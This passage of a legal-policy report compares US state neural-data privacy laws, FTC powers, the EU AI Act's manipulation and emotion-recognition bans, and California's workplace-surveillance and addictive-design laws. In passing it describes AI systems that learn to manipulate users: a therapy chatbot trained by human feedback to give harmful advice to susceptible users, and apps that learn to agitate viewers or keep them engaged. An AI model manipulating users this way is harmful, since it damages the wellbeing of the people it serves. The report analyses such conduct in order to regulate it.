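Spivack and Victory (2025), in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*, and Mathews (2025), in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*, compared the first four acts. With Vermont added, the main terms are these:

| State | Who must comply | Main duty | Enforcer | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Businesses and nonprofits, probably only above a certain size | Get consent before processing | Attorney general | Up to $20,000 per violation | August 7, 2024 |
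| California | For-profit businesses above a certain size | Limit use if the customer asks | Attorney general and the state privacy agency | Up to about $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional | January 1, 2025 |
| Montana | Read literally, only companies that handle genetic data | Get separate consent for separate uses | Attorney general | $2,500 per violation, plus actual damages | October 1, 2025 |
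| Connecticut | Most businesses that handle sensitive data | Get consent, and process only what is necessary | Attorney general | Up to $5,000 per willful violation | July 1, 2026 |
| Vermont | Nobody named | None | None | None | May 18, 2026 |

Colorado's and California's neural-data acts set no penalties, so those penalties come from the states' wider consumer and privacy laws. Montana's penalty is listed in the Montana Legislature's *30-23-106. Enforcement* (2023), and Connecticut's is listed in Recording Law's *CTDPA Compliance Checklist for Businesses (2026)* (2026). None of the five acts lets customers sue a company for misusing their brain data. California allows private suits only over data breaches, and Connecticut bars such suits altogether, according to FindLaw's *Connecticut General Statutes § 42-525*.

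In Colorado, a company needs consent before it processes sensitive data. If a customer withdraws consent, state rules require the company to delete the data or make it permanently anonymous or inaccessible. The company must also ask for consent again if the customer hasn't interacted with it for 24 months.

In California, a company may use a customer's neural data until the customer tells it to stop. Even then, it may keep using the data for certain business purposes and in ways that an average consumer would reasonably expect from the product. Customers can also have their data corrected or deleted and opt out of its sale.

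Montana has the longest list of actions that require consent. A company needs separate express consent to pass a person's neural data to a third party, which it must name, or to use the data beyond the product's primary purpose. It also needs express consent to sell the data or use it to market to that person. It needs consent to give the data to the person's employer or to a health, life or long-term care insurer.

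The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) forbids companies from processing sensitive data "unless such processing is reasonably necessary" for its purpose "and without obtaining the consumer's consent". The grammar is poor, and lawyers have read it differently. Spivack and Victory take it to mean that a company needs consent only for processing that isn't necessary, while Mathews treats the law as requiring consent in general. Mathews's reading seems better, because the legislature added the necessity test to an existing consent rule, in an act that mostly made the rules stricter.

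Connecticut's law also rules out some forms of consent, including acceptance of broad terms of use that bundle data processing with unrelated matters. The click on general terms that Emotiv relied on in Chile would probably not qualify. Withdrawing consent must be at least as easy as giving it, and the company has 15 days after withdrawal to stop processing.

Whether a state privacy law applies can also depend on a company's size. Neurable's 2024 privacy policy described the company as too small for state privacy laws to apply. Since July 2026, Connecticut's law has applied to businesses that process sensitive data about its residents, however few customers they have. Spivack and Victory report that Colorado's law has a threshold of 100,000 people a year, or 25,000 if the organization also earns money or gets discounts from selling personal data. Mathews, however, reports no threshold for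 neural data. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) changes only definitions, not thresholds, which supports Spivack and Victory's account.

### Brain scores and pulse scores

Only Connecticut leaves out the peripheral nerves. Its act covers only information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system". The omission may have been deliberate, because another Connecticut bill from the same year (LegiPlex, *Substitute Bill No. 1356*) used the phrase "central or peripheral". Mathews suggests that legislators thought peripheral signals were less sensitive.

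California and Montana narrow the wider definition so that it doesn't cover everything a body does. California excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". Montana excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, and gives pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate as examples.

In California, a stress score from an EEG headband is probably neural data, while an equally accurate score from a watch's pulse sensor is not. Victory and Mathews both criticize this kind of distinction.

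The Neurorights Foundation defends the narrow definition. In a note, it advises other states not to protect data "inferred from nonneural information gathered by biosensors", because lawmakers in all four states considered doing so and rejected it. The Foundation attributes the opposition to such data being "much less sensitive" and to companies that have an interest in keeping each kind unregulated. The American Medical Association also opposes widening the definition. In June 2025 its policy-making body called data from other biosensors a distinct category with its own regulatory needs.

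This is probably right about the politics. The state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed even California's narrow bill, according to the State Assembly committee that analyzed it. But it is doubtful as a judgment about how sensitive the data are. In the laboratory, chest and wrist sensors detected stress well in new people, while two of three EEG emotion decoders failed on new people and new film clips. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it gives no reason to think that a pulse reveals much less than a brain recording from a consumer headset.

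State law can still protect pulse data without treating it as neural data. In Connecticut, sensitive data includes any personal data that a company uses to identify a consumer's physical or mental health condition, diagnosis or "status". A stress score might qualify, whichever sensor it came from, if a court accepted that stress is a health status. Because that clause depends on what the company infers, it suits body signals better than any of the definitions of neural data do.

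### Clauses that depend on purpose

Colorado and California both attach a condition about what the company is trying to do, and either condition could exclude most consumer products.

Colorado protects "biological data", which is data about a person's body or its functions that someone uses, or intends to use, "for identification purposes". The definition ends: "'Biological data' includes neural data." Victory and Mathews conclude that the law protects neural data only when someone uses it for identification. Hardly any company does that, so Victory doubts that the law covers many consumer products, if any.

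The act also supports a broader reading, in which its last sentence on biological data could place all neural data in the category, whatever its use. In their opening declaration, the legislators listed biological data and neural data as separate additions to the privacy law, and applied the condition about identification only to biological data. They also declared that neural data always contains information that may link it to an identifiable person. If so, Emotiv is wrong to say that EEG "on its own" is not personal information. But a declaration of purpose doesn't override a definition, and until a Colorado court decides the point, a headset maker can argue that it owes its customers no special duty.

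CalMatters' *SB 1223* (2024) summarizes the right to limit the use of sensitive information under California's general privacy act. Victory explains that the act grants this right only when a company collects or processes the information to infer characteristics about a consumer.

This makes some sense, because a headset that lets a paralyzed person move a cursor need not infer anything about that person's character or mood, whereas headphones that report focus plainly do. A system that learns directly from the raw signal is a harder case. For example, a commercial version of the EE-Motion music website could use a network that takes in the EEG and outputs a song, with no valence or arousal index in between. The company could then claim that it infers no characteristics, although the network would have to respond to something about the listener for the EEG to be useful.

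Even if the right applied, it might not help, because California lets a company continue uses that consumers expect. A person who buys earbuds that adapt music to their brain activity presumably expects them to do so.

### Montana's genetic-testing problem

The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) added neural data to the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act but kept the old definition of who must comply. Under that definition, an "entity" is an organization that sells genetic tests to consumers or that collects, uses or analyzes genetic data. The current code section, the Montana Legislature's *30-23-102. Definitions* (2025), has the same wording. Some consent clauses also still refer to the entity's "genetic testing product or service".

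Read literally, Montana's act applies the strictest consent rules in the country to a DNA-testing company that also sells headbands, but not to a company that sells only headbands. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) points out that legislators could have extended the act to neurotechnology makers but did not. Mathews nevertheless advises companies that the act covers any organization handling Montana residents' neural data.

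The text favors the literal reading, but the act's purpose favors a broader one. The legislators complained that consumer neurotechnology operates "without regulation or data protection standards", which suggests they meant the law to cover those products. The definitions also apply only "unless the context clearly indicates otherwise", and a sympathetic judge could rely on that phrase to apply the act to headset makers. A company would still have a strong defense, because correcting such an oversight is usually the legislature's job. A short amendment would be enough. For example, Illinois SB 2994, a 2026 bill with much of the same language, applies to companies that offer "consumer neurotechnology products or services".

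### One wristband in five states

Meta's EMG wristband, which reads muscle signals, shows how much these choices matter. Here is how the same recording would probably fare:

| State | Is it neural data? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Probably, as a measure of peripheral nerve activity | Consent, unless the identification clause excludes it |
| California | Arguable | No right to limit its use while the band only reads gestures |
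| Montana | Probably not, because the act excludes "motor activity" | Nothing, and Meta may not be an "entity" anyway |
| Connecticut | Probably not, because the nerves are peripheral | The ordinary rules for personal data |
| Vermont | The act has no definition | No duty on anyone |

Whether California's definition covers the band is arguable. The electrodes pick up signals from muscle fibers, and Meta maintains that the technology measures muscles and not the brain. If a muscle's signal is "nonneural information", a command inferred from it falls outside the definition. But each pulse in the muscle closely follows the firing of a motor neuron, so the band arguably measures nerve activity that the muscle has amplified. The same argument could even cast doubt on the answer in Connecticut, because the cell bodies of those motor neurons are in the spinal cord, which is part of the central nervous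 system. The legislators probably did not intend that reading, but their definition does not rule it out.

Suppose Meta used the signal to judge wearers' reactions to advertisements, which it is not known to do. In California, the purpose would then be to infer a characteristic, so wearers could tell Meta to stop if the signal counted as neural. In Colorado, a company relying on the identification clause would be in the same position as before, because it still wouldn't be identifying anyone. Connecticut would probably require consent, but only because its rule on new purposes applies to all personal data. For this wristband, a general rule about purpose would protect wearers more than the special category would.

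### Vermont's rights without duties

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (Act 101, 2026) states that Vermont recognizes six rights. These include "mental and neural data privacy", freedom of thought, nondiscrimination in neurotechnology, the right to change one's decisions about neurotechnology, and protection from unauthorized alterations to "mental functions critical to personality".

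The sixth right, which matters most for optimization, is protection from neurotechnological interventions in the mind and from "unauthorized access to or manipulation of an individual's brain activity". None of the other four acts gives people a right against manipulation. Colorado's and Montana's legislators both mentioned in their findings that neurotechnology can "manipulate brain activity", but their acts regulate the data.

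Vermont's act identifies the danger but imposes no duties on companies, gives agencies no powers and provides no remedy for injured people. It doesn't define "neurotechnology" or "manipulation", even though every sound or picture alters brain activity to some degree. It also doesn't explain who can authorize an intervention, or whether a customer does so by accepting a license agreement. In Chile, Guido Girardi could use an established court action for enforcing constitutional rights. A Vermonter would have to persuade a judge to allow a claim based on a single sentence recognizing rights.

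The original bill, H.814, was much stronger. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes a version that defined "brain-computer interface" and "conscious bypass", set a deadline for deleting neural data once a person revoked consent, and let individuals sue. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) adds that the bill would have prohibited using a brain-computer interface to bypass a person's conscious decision-making without specific, written, informed consent. The firm rightly calls that clause an outlier, since most other proposals concerned notice, consent and deletion. The clause would have limited what a device does to a person even when the company held the data lawfully, though it would not have covered a feed that learned from clicks.

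The legislature replaced all this with a requirement that Vermont's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council report by January 15, 2027. The council must recommend any further changes to the law, including protections for neurological rights and definitions of the relevant terms. The council could recommend restoring the clause on conscious decision-making, but for now the rights are best understood as a statement of intent.

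### The other bills of 2026

Cooley counted nine neural-data bills in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. Besides Vermont's, they included these:

- Alabama HB 263 would restrict the use of neural data to what an average consumer expects from the product, and would restrict marketing based on it. A company could go further if it first notified the consumer and offered a chance to refuse. The penalty would be up to $3,000 per violation.
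- Illinois SB 2994 would let individuals sue for $2,500, or $15,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, or for their actual damages if those were higher.
- Illinois HB 5179 would require deletion within 30 days after a person withdrew consent, and would presume at least $10,000 in damage from an unlawful transfer.
- Virginia HB 654 would count neural data as biometric data.
- New York's budget bills would bring neural data under new rules for data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with.

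California's AB 1883, on employers' surveillance of workers, belongs with the rules on emotion recognition.

Vermont passed the reduced version of its bill. The other bills were still proposals when Morrison Foerster surveyed them in March 2026, and Vermont's example suggests that early drafts don't reliably predict what legislatures will enact.

Under HB 5179's unusual definition, a "neural device" would have to be capable of modifying how the central nervous system responds to its environment. A headband that only reports focus might therefore not be covered, while earbuds that measured slow waves and played noise to strengthen them could be. That definition would make sense for anyone worried about influence, but the duties attached to it are still mostly disclosure, consent and deletion.

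Connecticut's legislators amended their privacy law again within a year. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026), with changes set to take effect on October 1, 2026, keeps the existing definition of neural data. It bans the sale of precise location data outright, but companies can still sell neural data if the customer consents.

The act also forbids retailers and delivery services from using "surveillance pricing", which means setting a customized price for someone based on personal data gathered by technology such as cameras, sensors or biometric monitoring. The exceptions are mainly for discounts. The rule restricts how data is used, and it covers data about a pulse or a yawn as well as an EEG. The shopping app that learned to spot tired customers could not charge them more for a kettle because they were tired, but it could still choose that moment to offer them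 the kettle at the usual price.

Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* reports that in September 2026 California's governor vetoed a broader bill against selling and sharing geolocation, biometric and other sensitive information, on the ground that a "categorical ban" was "a step too far". The veto was a defeat for privacy campaigners, but it made little difference to optimization, because a company doesn't need to sell data to train its own product on its own customers.

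No state appears to have taken action against a company over neural data yet. Recording Law mentions a first settlement under Connecticut's privacy act, but the act has covered neural data only since July 2026. Companies, like everyone else, can therefore only guess how strictly attorneys general will read these clauses.

### What federal law adds

No federal statute deals specifically with neural data. The most prominent attempt, the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act (MIND Act), has stalled in the Senate, where three Democrats introduced it in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, to study how the law should treat neural data and report to Congress, but it would not regulate companies directly. The study would also cover related signals, such as heart-rate variability, eye movements, voice and facial expression.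 That range is wider than any of the state definitions, though legislators can more easily agree on a broad study than a broad prohibition.

The FTC already has a general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Antonopoulos's November 2026 analysis, *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, this power can cover the collection, use and sharing of neural data, and the FTC's rule on health-data breaches probably applies as well. The analysis adds that the FTC's reach is limited because the commission can't directly regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration oversees, and must apply its tests for unfairness and deception case by case.

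Deception is the simpler test. If a company sold a headset as a way to relax but trained it to keep the wearer agitated, its advertising would be misleading. Neurable could also face an FTC case if it broke its promise not to use brainwave data to personalize its marketing. This test has limited reach because companies can avoid deception by promising less.

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The test doesn't depend on whether data comes from nerves, whether it identifies someone, or what type of sensor recorded it. It could in principle apply to a system's objective. The FTC could argue that training an app to agitate people is itself an unfair practice, even if every user had agreed to the recording.

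Winning such a case would be hard. In a 1980 policy statement, the commission wrote that emotional impact and other subjective harms would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Evidence of lost money, lost sleep or damage to health would help. A court might well call the brief anger that hostile posts caused on X a real injury but not a substantial one. The same statement accepts that a small harm to many people can count as substantial, and the total across millions of users could be large, but the commission would first have to prove that the harm was of a kind that can make a practice unfair.

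### How far consent and minimization reach

The state acts do not limit what a company may train a product to maximize. They may still make some objectives harder to pursue, because they set conditions on the data that training requires.

Suppose a company sells earbuds that record EEG to deepen sleep, and its managers decide that the software should also learn which sounds make people renew their subscriptions. In Connecticut, the company would need consent for any new purpose that was neither necessary to nor compatible with the purposes it had already disclosed. The 2025 act applied this to a "material" new purpose, and the 2026 act deletes that word. To judge compatibility, the company has to consider what customers reasonably expected and how the new processing might affect them. Montana's act, if it applied to the company, would require separate consent for a use beyond the product's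 primary purpose. Some customers would refuse, and the request would reveal the plan to journalists and regulators.

Minimization, the duty to collect no more data than a purpose requires, can slow a system's learning. If the earbuds could upload only one night in ten, the software would need about ten times as many nights to learn the same rule. Random sensor errors likewise slowed the two-state feed without changing the rule it learned.

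A more basic problem is that the company chooses the purpose against which necessity is judged. Connecticut limits collection to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes disclosed to the consumer. A record of the wearer's reactions to advertisements is excessive if the disclosed purpose is deeper sleep, but almost any recording will help if the purpose is to "personalize and improve your experience". The duty prevents a company from collecting data it doesn't need for its objective, but a worse objective may require more data.

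Connecticut also exempts internal research, where most optimization takes place. The duties on companies do not restrict their ability to use data internally to "conduct internal research to develop, improve or repair products, services or technology". A program that compares data from thousands of nights and ships the settings with the best results looks very much like such research. Chile's Supreme Court, by contrast, treated research on a customer's brain data as a reason to require detailed consent.

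Montana's law has a different gap. A company needs consent to market to people based on their neural data, but the law doesn't count "customized content or offers" within the company's own apps and services as marketing. A recommender that uses affective signals inside a headset app provides customized content, and its recommendations for the company's own upgrades are offers. The company would still need general consent to use the data, but not the special consent for marketing.

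Connecticut's right to opt out of profiling doesn't help these customers either. It applies when an automated decision affects matters such as loans, housing, insurance, jobs or health care, so it doesn't cover a decision to play an upsetting song at midnight.

Withdrawing consent also doesn't undo what a system has already learned. A customer in Colorado can have her recordings deleted, but if the software has learned from them that a certain rhythm keeps people listening, that knowledge stays in the software and will also work on customers who never agreed to anything. The state neural-data acts don't mention models, but the FTC has occasionally made companies delete them along with the data. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models developed with its users' pictures.

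Colorado's and Montana's acts make consent the main safeguard, but their legislators' own findings give reasons to doubt that consent protects anyone. The legislators found that users can't decide what neural information they disclose and are unlikely to understand how much of it companies can decode, now or later. These findings would have supported a limit on use, or a fiduciary duty to act in the customer's interest, at least as well as they support a consent requirement.

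The Connecticut act has the clause that comes closest to limiting what a system optimizes for, though the clause is not about neural data. If a company knows that some users of an online service are under 18, or willfully disregards the fact, the company may not use any design feature "to significantly increase, sustain or extend" a minor's use of the service. Consent could lift this ban before the 2025 act but no longer can. A headset app that learned which clips kept a 15-year-old watching could violate the ban whether it learned from EEG, pulse or clicks, and even if the data never left the device. The ban doesn't cover the use of a physical product, so a company could argue about where the headset ends and the app begins. It also doesn't protect adults, and it covers only time spent, so an app that made a teenager miserable without affecting how long they used it would comply.

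## Reading the statutes: rules aimed at manipulation and emotion recognition

Like Connecticut's rule on design features for minors, a few other laws restrict what a company infers about people or does to them, instead of protecting one kind of data. The most ambitious is the European Union's AI Act, whose ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025. California enacted two narrower laws in September 2026. The main binding rules are these:

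| Rule | What it restricts | Which signals it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulation by AI that is likely to cause significant harm | Any, or none | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | Inferring emotions at work and in education | Body measurements, including EEG | €35 million or 7% |
| AI Act, Article 50(3) | Using emotion recognition without telling people | Body measurements, including EEG | €15 million or 3% |
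| California AB 1883 | Employers' use of AI to infer emotions or collect neural data | Any, for emotions | $500 per violation |
| California AB 1709 | Personalized feeds and autoplay for users under 16 | Most information linked to the user | $50,000 per affected minor |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Deceptive or manipulative interfaces on online platforms | Any, or none | 6% of worldwide turnover |
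| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms that offer only profiled recommendations | Any personal data used for profiling | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Where the AI Act gives two figures, the higher one is normally the limit.

### The four parts of the manipulation ban

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions are met: the AI system uses a certain kind of technique, the technique distorts someone's behavior, the distortion comes from impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain each condition at length. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. The Commission favors a narrow reading of the bans because they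 carry the highest fines in the Act.

The technique must be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". A sound too quiet to notice is subliminal, and a chatbot that falsely reports a successful flight booking is deceptive. The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative", but the Commission takes it to mean techniques that aim to influence behavior in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system uses background sounds or images to make users more anxious, which influences their behavior to the point of significant harm. This resembles the headset app that learned to agitate its viewer.

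The ban doesn't require a human to intend the manipulation, even though it uses the word "purposefully". The Commission says it covers systems that learn manipulative techniques by themselves, and specifically mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is how the therapy chatbot learned to give harmful advice to susceptible users. The ban exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The guidelines don't include a test for distinguishing incidental from learned manipulation, so regulators would probably need something like Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison with a system that can't influence its users.

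A warning label is not a complete defense either, because the ban can cover influence that people notice but can't resist.

Under the second part, the technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior. The Commission distinguishes this objective from the product's stated purpose, and accepts that it can be one the system itself pursues. A regulator could therefore examine what the software was trained to maximize, even if the product is labeled "relaxation." None of the American neural-data statutes calls for that inquiry. Even with such an objective, a system breaks the law only if the other conditions are also met.

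Under the third part of the ban, the system must cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". A change of mood alone therefore falls outside the ban. Suppose the headset app leaves a viewer furious, and she takes off the headset and goes to bed. She is worse off, but it is hard to say which decision the app distorted.

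The case is stronger if she keeps watching, because the Commission recommends consumer law as a guide to this part, and its 2021 guidance on unfair commercial practices treats continuing to scroll a feed as a decision. Regulators also don't have to prove that behavior changed, only that the technique was likely to change it. They normally consider an average member of the targeted group, but they can examine the effect on one individual when the manipulation is personalized. This matters for a system that treats most users well but manipulates the few who are susceptible.

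Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Short-term, reversible effects may not count "unless they occur frequently". One evening of the brief anger that hostile posts caused on X would surely not count. It might if repeated over a thousand evenings, but nobody has measured what that does to a person. For most consumer products, significant harm is probably the hardest part to prove.

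### The Commission's examples

One example in the guidelines is a game that players control with headgear that detects brain activity. The game uses AI to secretly train players' brains to reveal sensitive information, such as bank details, in a way that can cause significant harm. The Commission says the ban would cover this, though not brain-computer interfaces in general. The example is an odd choice for a ban on manipulation, since the harm comes mostly from what the company finds out. It would have been more useful if the headgear changed what the player wanted.

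Another example is an affective-signal recommender, a music platform that infers users' emotions and plays songs to match their moods while avoiding too many depressing ones. The European Commission considers significant harm unlikely because users "are just listening to music". That seems right for the system described. But the Commission doesn't specify what the platform rewards, and a version trained to maximize listening time might learn that sad listeners stay longer. Limiting depressing songs would then conflict with the system's objective.

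The guidelines treat AI companions similarly. Their examples of psychological harm include a companion that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behavior. The ban does not cover a companion that uses "affective computing" to keep users more engaged without causing unhealthy attachment. Both companions could run on the same software with the same reward, and the difference in their effects on users might appear only after months of use.

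The Commission accepts that subliminal techniques for learning a language are not manipulative if the system discloses them and the user freely agrees. By the same reasoning, earbuds that play pink noise to a sleeping customer who bought them for that purpose should not count as manipulative either. If the earbuds also learned which sounds made people renew their subscriptions, the customer's consent to better sleep would not obviously cover that.

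Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban also requires significant harm. The Commission's examples include services that use addictive reward schedules to keep children dependent, and a system that reads the emotions of mentally disabled people to support them but also steers them into buying useless health products. Loneliness and fatigue aren't on the list of vulnerabilities, but Article 5(1)(a) can still apply to a system that exploits them.

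The Act exempts research done before a product reaches the market, so a laboratory may study manipulative techniques. The exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions, and a company therefore couldn't defend an experiment on its paying customers as research. Connecticut's exemption for internal research might protect such an experiment.

### Objections to the ban

The Commission says ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself, so a ban on manipulation should not threaten the whole business of advertisers, who are paid to change how people feel about products. It describes persuasion as open about its methods and respectful of people's ability to choose, and manipulation as usually covert. Its example of manipulation is a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

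This answer may be less reassuring to companies than it sounds. In the Commission's account, persuasion also involves explaining the system's "objectives and functioning", and few companies tell people what number their recommender or advertising systems are trained to raise. But a company that doesn't fit this description still hasn't broken the law unless its system causes significant harm, and selling someone one overpriced kettle would not meet that threshold.

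In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the EU to pause major parts of the Act for two years, calling its rules unclear and overlapping. Lawmakers later delayed some of the rules, but not the manipulation ban. I think the complaint is partly justified for that ban, since the Act doesn't define "significant harm", although the harm requirement mostly protects companies. A fixed threshold for psychological harm would be clearer, but the evidence to set one doesn't exist yet.

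### Emotions at work and in school

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Nobody has to prove harm or a distorted decision, which makes this ban much easier to apply than the ban on manipulation.

The Commission limits the AI Act's workplace ban on emotion recognition to inferences from biometric data. The Act defines that term more broadly than most laws do, because the data doesn't have to identify anyone. It can include EEG, heartbeats, eye movements, voice, facial expressions and the way a person types, so an employer can't escape the ban by using a pulse sensor instead of an EEG headband. Software that judges mood from the words of an email is outside the ban because the words are not biometric data.

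The ban covers job applicants as well as staff, and applies to remote work. A call center can't use AI to track whether its employees sound angry, but it can use the same software on its customers. It can also use the software to train employees if the results don't reach human resources or affect promotion. An online language course may use emotion recognition if students choose the course, but a school may not require students to use such a course.

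Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions, so an employer may monitor drivers for tiredness. But the Commission does treat an employee's boredom and a student's attention as covered. With the brain-sensing headphones that report both focus and fatigue, a school could presumably look at the fatigue score but not the focus score, even though both come from the same electrodes.

There are exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission reads them narrowly:

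- Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices. A system that screens staff for burnout or depression doesn't qualify.
- Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to prevent theft.
- An employer can't monitor general stress levels, but may monitor stress or lack of concentration where it creates a specific danger, such as around hazardous chemicals.
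- An employer who collects data under an exception can't reuse it to judge performance.

Backers of workplace brain scanning argue that it will make workers happier and more productive. The Commission cites this argument, but replies that workers have less power than their employers and that constant monitoring through wearables may increase stress. The Act also relies on doubts about whether emotion recognition works. Those doubts are the weaker reason for a permanent ban, because sensors may improve. The argument about power would still apply if they did, because an accurate stress score would give an employer more power over a worker.

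### Disclosure everywhere else

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally lawful in the EU. The Commission says the emotion ban does not cover advertising that adapts to customers' voices or typing, including "intelligent billboards". Under Article 50(3), anyone who operates an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, unless the use is private.

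The duty to give notice is fairly modest. The headset app could comply with a notice that it estimates users' emotional arousal, even if the notice omits that the app has learned to raise that arousal. The shopping app that times its offers for when customers are tired might not have to give any notice, because fatigue isn't an emotion under the Act. The manipulation ban could still apply to the shopping app, but only if the offers caused significant harm.

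The Act also classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings stricter duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight. A provider would have to look for foreseeable risks to health and fundamental rights. For a system that adapts to a user's arousal, a serious assessment should cover what happens when the software learns to increase that arousal.

Those duties are not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties for systems such as these will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the disclosure duty kept its original date of August 2, 2026. The delay gives companies time to prepare while standards are still being written, but it leaves consumers with a notice as their main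 protection for another year.

The amendments added two bans without weakening the existing ones. The new bans cover AI that produces intimate images without consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that both took effect on December 2, 2026. Neither is about brain or body signals.

Enforcement is at an early stage, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls it highly fragmented. In Denmark, for example, the digital agency supervises the bans on manipulation and workplace emotion recognition, while the data-protection authority supervises other bans, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited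 practices, which included the telemarketing industry (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). The 2026 amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office more power over AI built into very large platforms, so one regulator may oversee the biggest recommender systems.

### California's workplace law

California's AB 1883 became law on September 30, 2026. The enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026) forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. California laws generally take effect on the January 1 after they are enacted, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

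The clause on emotions doesn't mention the source of the inference, so it covers inferences from a pulse, a face or a brain recording, and apparently also from the wording of an email, which the European ban leaves out. The law is narrower than the European ban in other respects. It protects employees, defined as people an employer employs, so it seems to leave out job applicants. It also doesn't define "emotional state", and employers will probably argue that focus and fatigue are not emotional states.

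The clause on neural data is stricter than anything in the state privacy statutes, because an employee's consent doesn't lift the ban. It covers measurements of both the central and the peripheral nervous system, whatever their purpose. A warehouse that gave its staff EMG wristbands to control machinery might break the law even if the bands only read gestures. That would depend on whether a court regarded the wristbands as a surveillance tool, which the definition is broad enough to allow.

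The safety exception is ambiguous. The law doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that an employer may infer emotions for safety purposes, or that safety tools are allowed only if they don't infer emotions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the law expressly took the second position. Legislators later dropped that wording, which favors the first reading. If that reading is correct, California's exception is wider than Europe's because it neither requires the tool to be necessary nor limits what the employer does with the results.

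Another exception covers aircraft development and national security, military, space and defense work, but only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract.

An employer who breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, but the text doesn't explain how to count violations. For a company that scans 1,000 workers, the maximum could be $500 if the tool is one violation, or $500,000 if each worker counts separately. The Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, can investigate and bring a case, and so can a public prosecutor. They can also ask a court for punitive damages, legal costs and an order to stop the practice.

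The act is better read as giving workers no private right to sue, though press accounts differ on this point. Earlier drafts included that right, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that amendments in a Senate committee removed it, and the enacted text contains no clause that authorizes an employee to bring a case. One sentence, apparently left over from the earlier drafts, still lists "an employee" with the commissioner and a prosecutor as those who may recover a penalty. A worker's lawyer could cite that sentence, or try California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees seek civil penalties for many violations of the labor code.

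Business groups opposed the bill, which was much narrower by the end. The May 2026 version also restricted inferences from a worker's gait and some uses of facial recognition, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). Employers commonly object that such laws interfere with safety and security systems and invite expensive lawsuits. The final exceptions and the removal of the private right to sue largely address those concerns. Arguing for the bill at a hearing, a Teamsters representative said that emotion recognition can produce biased results and put workers' safety at risk, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee moves bill to curb invasive workplace surveillance*.

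This law protects workers, because an employer who can't infer emotions can't easily train a system on them, but it gives the same people no protection outside work.

### Rules on addictive design

AB 1709, which became law on September 10, 2026, regulates the recommender itself. It bars platforms from providing users under 16 with an "addictive feature", meaning one "intended to maximize engagement" that foreseeably leads to compulsive use (CalMatters, *AB 1709*, 2026). The law lists two such features, addictive feeds and autoplay, and lets the state attorney general add more.

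The reference to maximizing engagement is about as close as an American statute comes to naming an objective in the engineering sense, but it may matter less than it seems. If every feature the statute lists counts as addictive by definition, a platform that offers autoplay breaks the law regardless of what its engineers were trying to maximize. If maximizing engagement is a separate condition, the platform can argue that its system rewards satisfaction instead, and someone will have to examine how the system was trained.

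An addictive feed selects or ranks media shared by users, based on information associated with the user or the user's device. A pulse reading from a watch would normally count as such information. But the definition makes an exception for information that isn't persistently associated with the user and doesn't concern earlier interactions with media. A company might claim that exception for a feed that used each pulse reading once and then deleted it. The claim would be weak if the pulse was the user's reaction to the previous clip, because the reading would then concern an earlier interaction with media.

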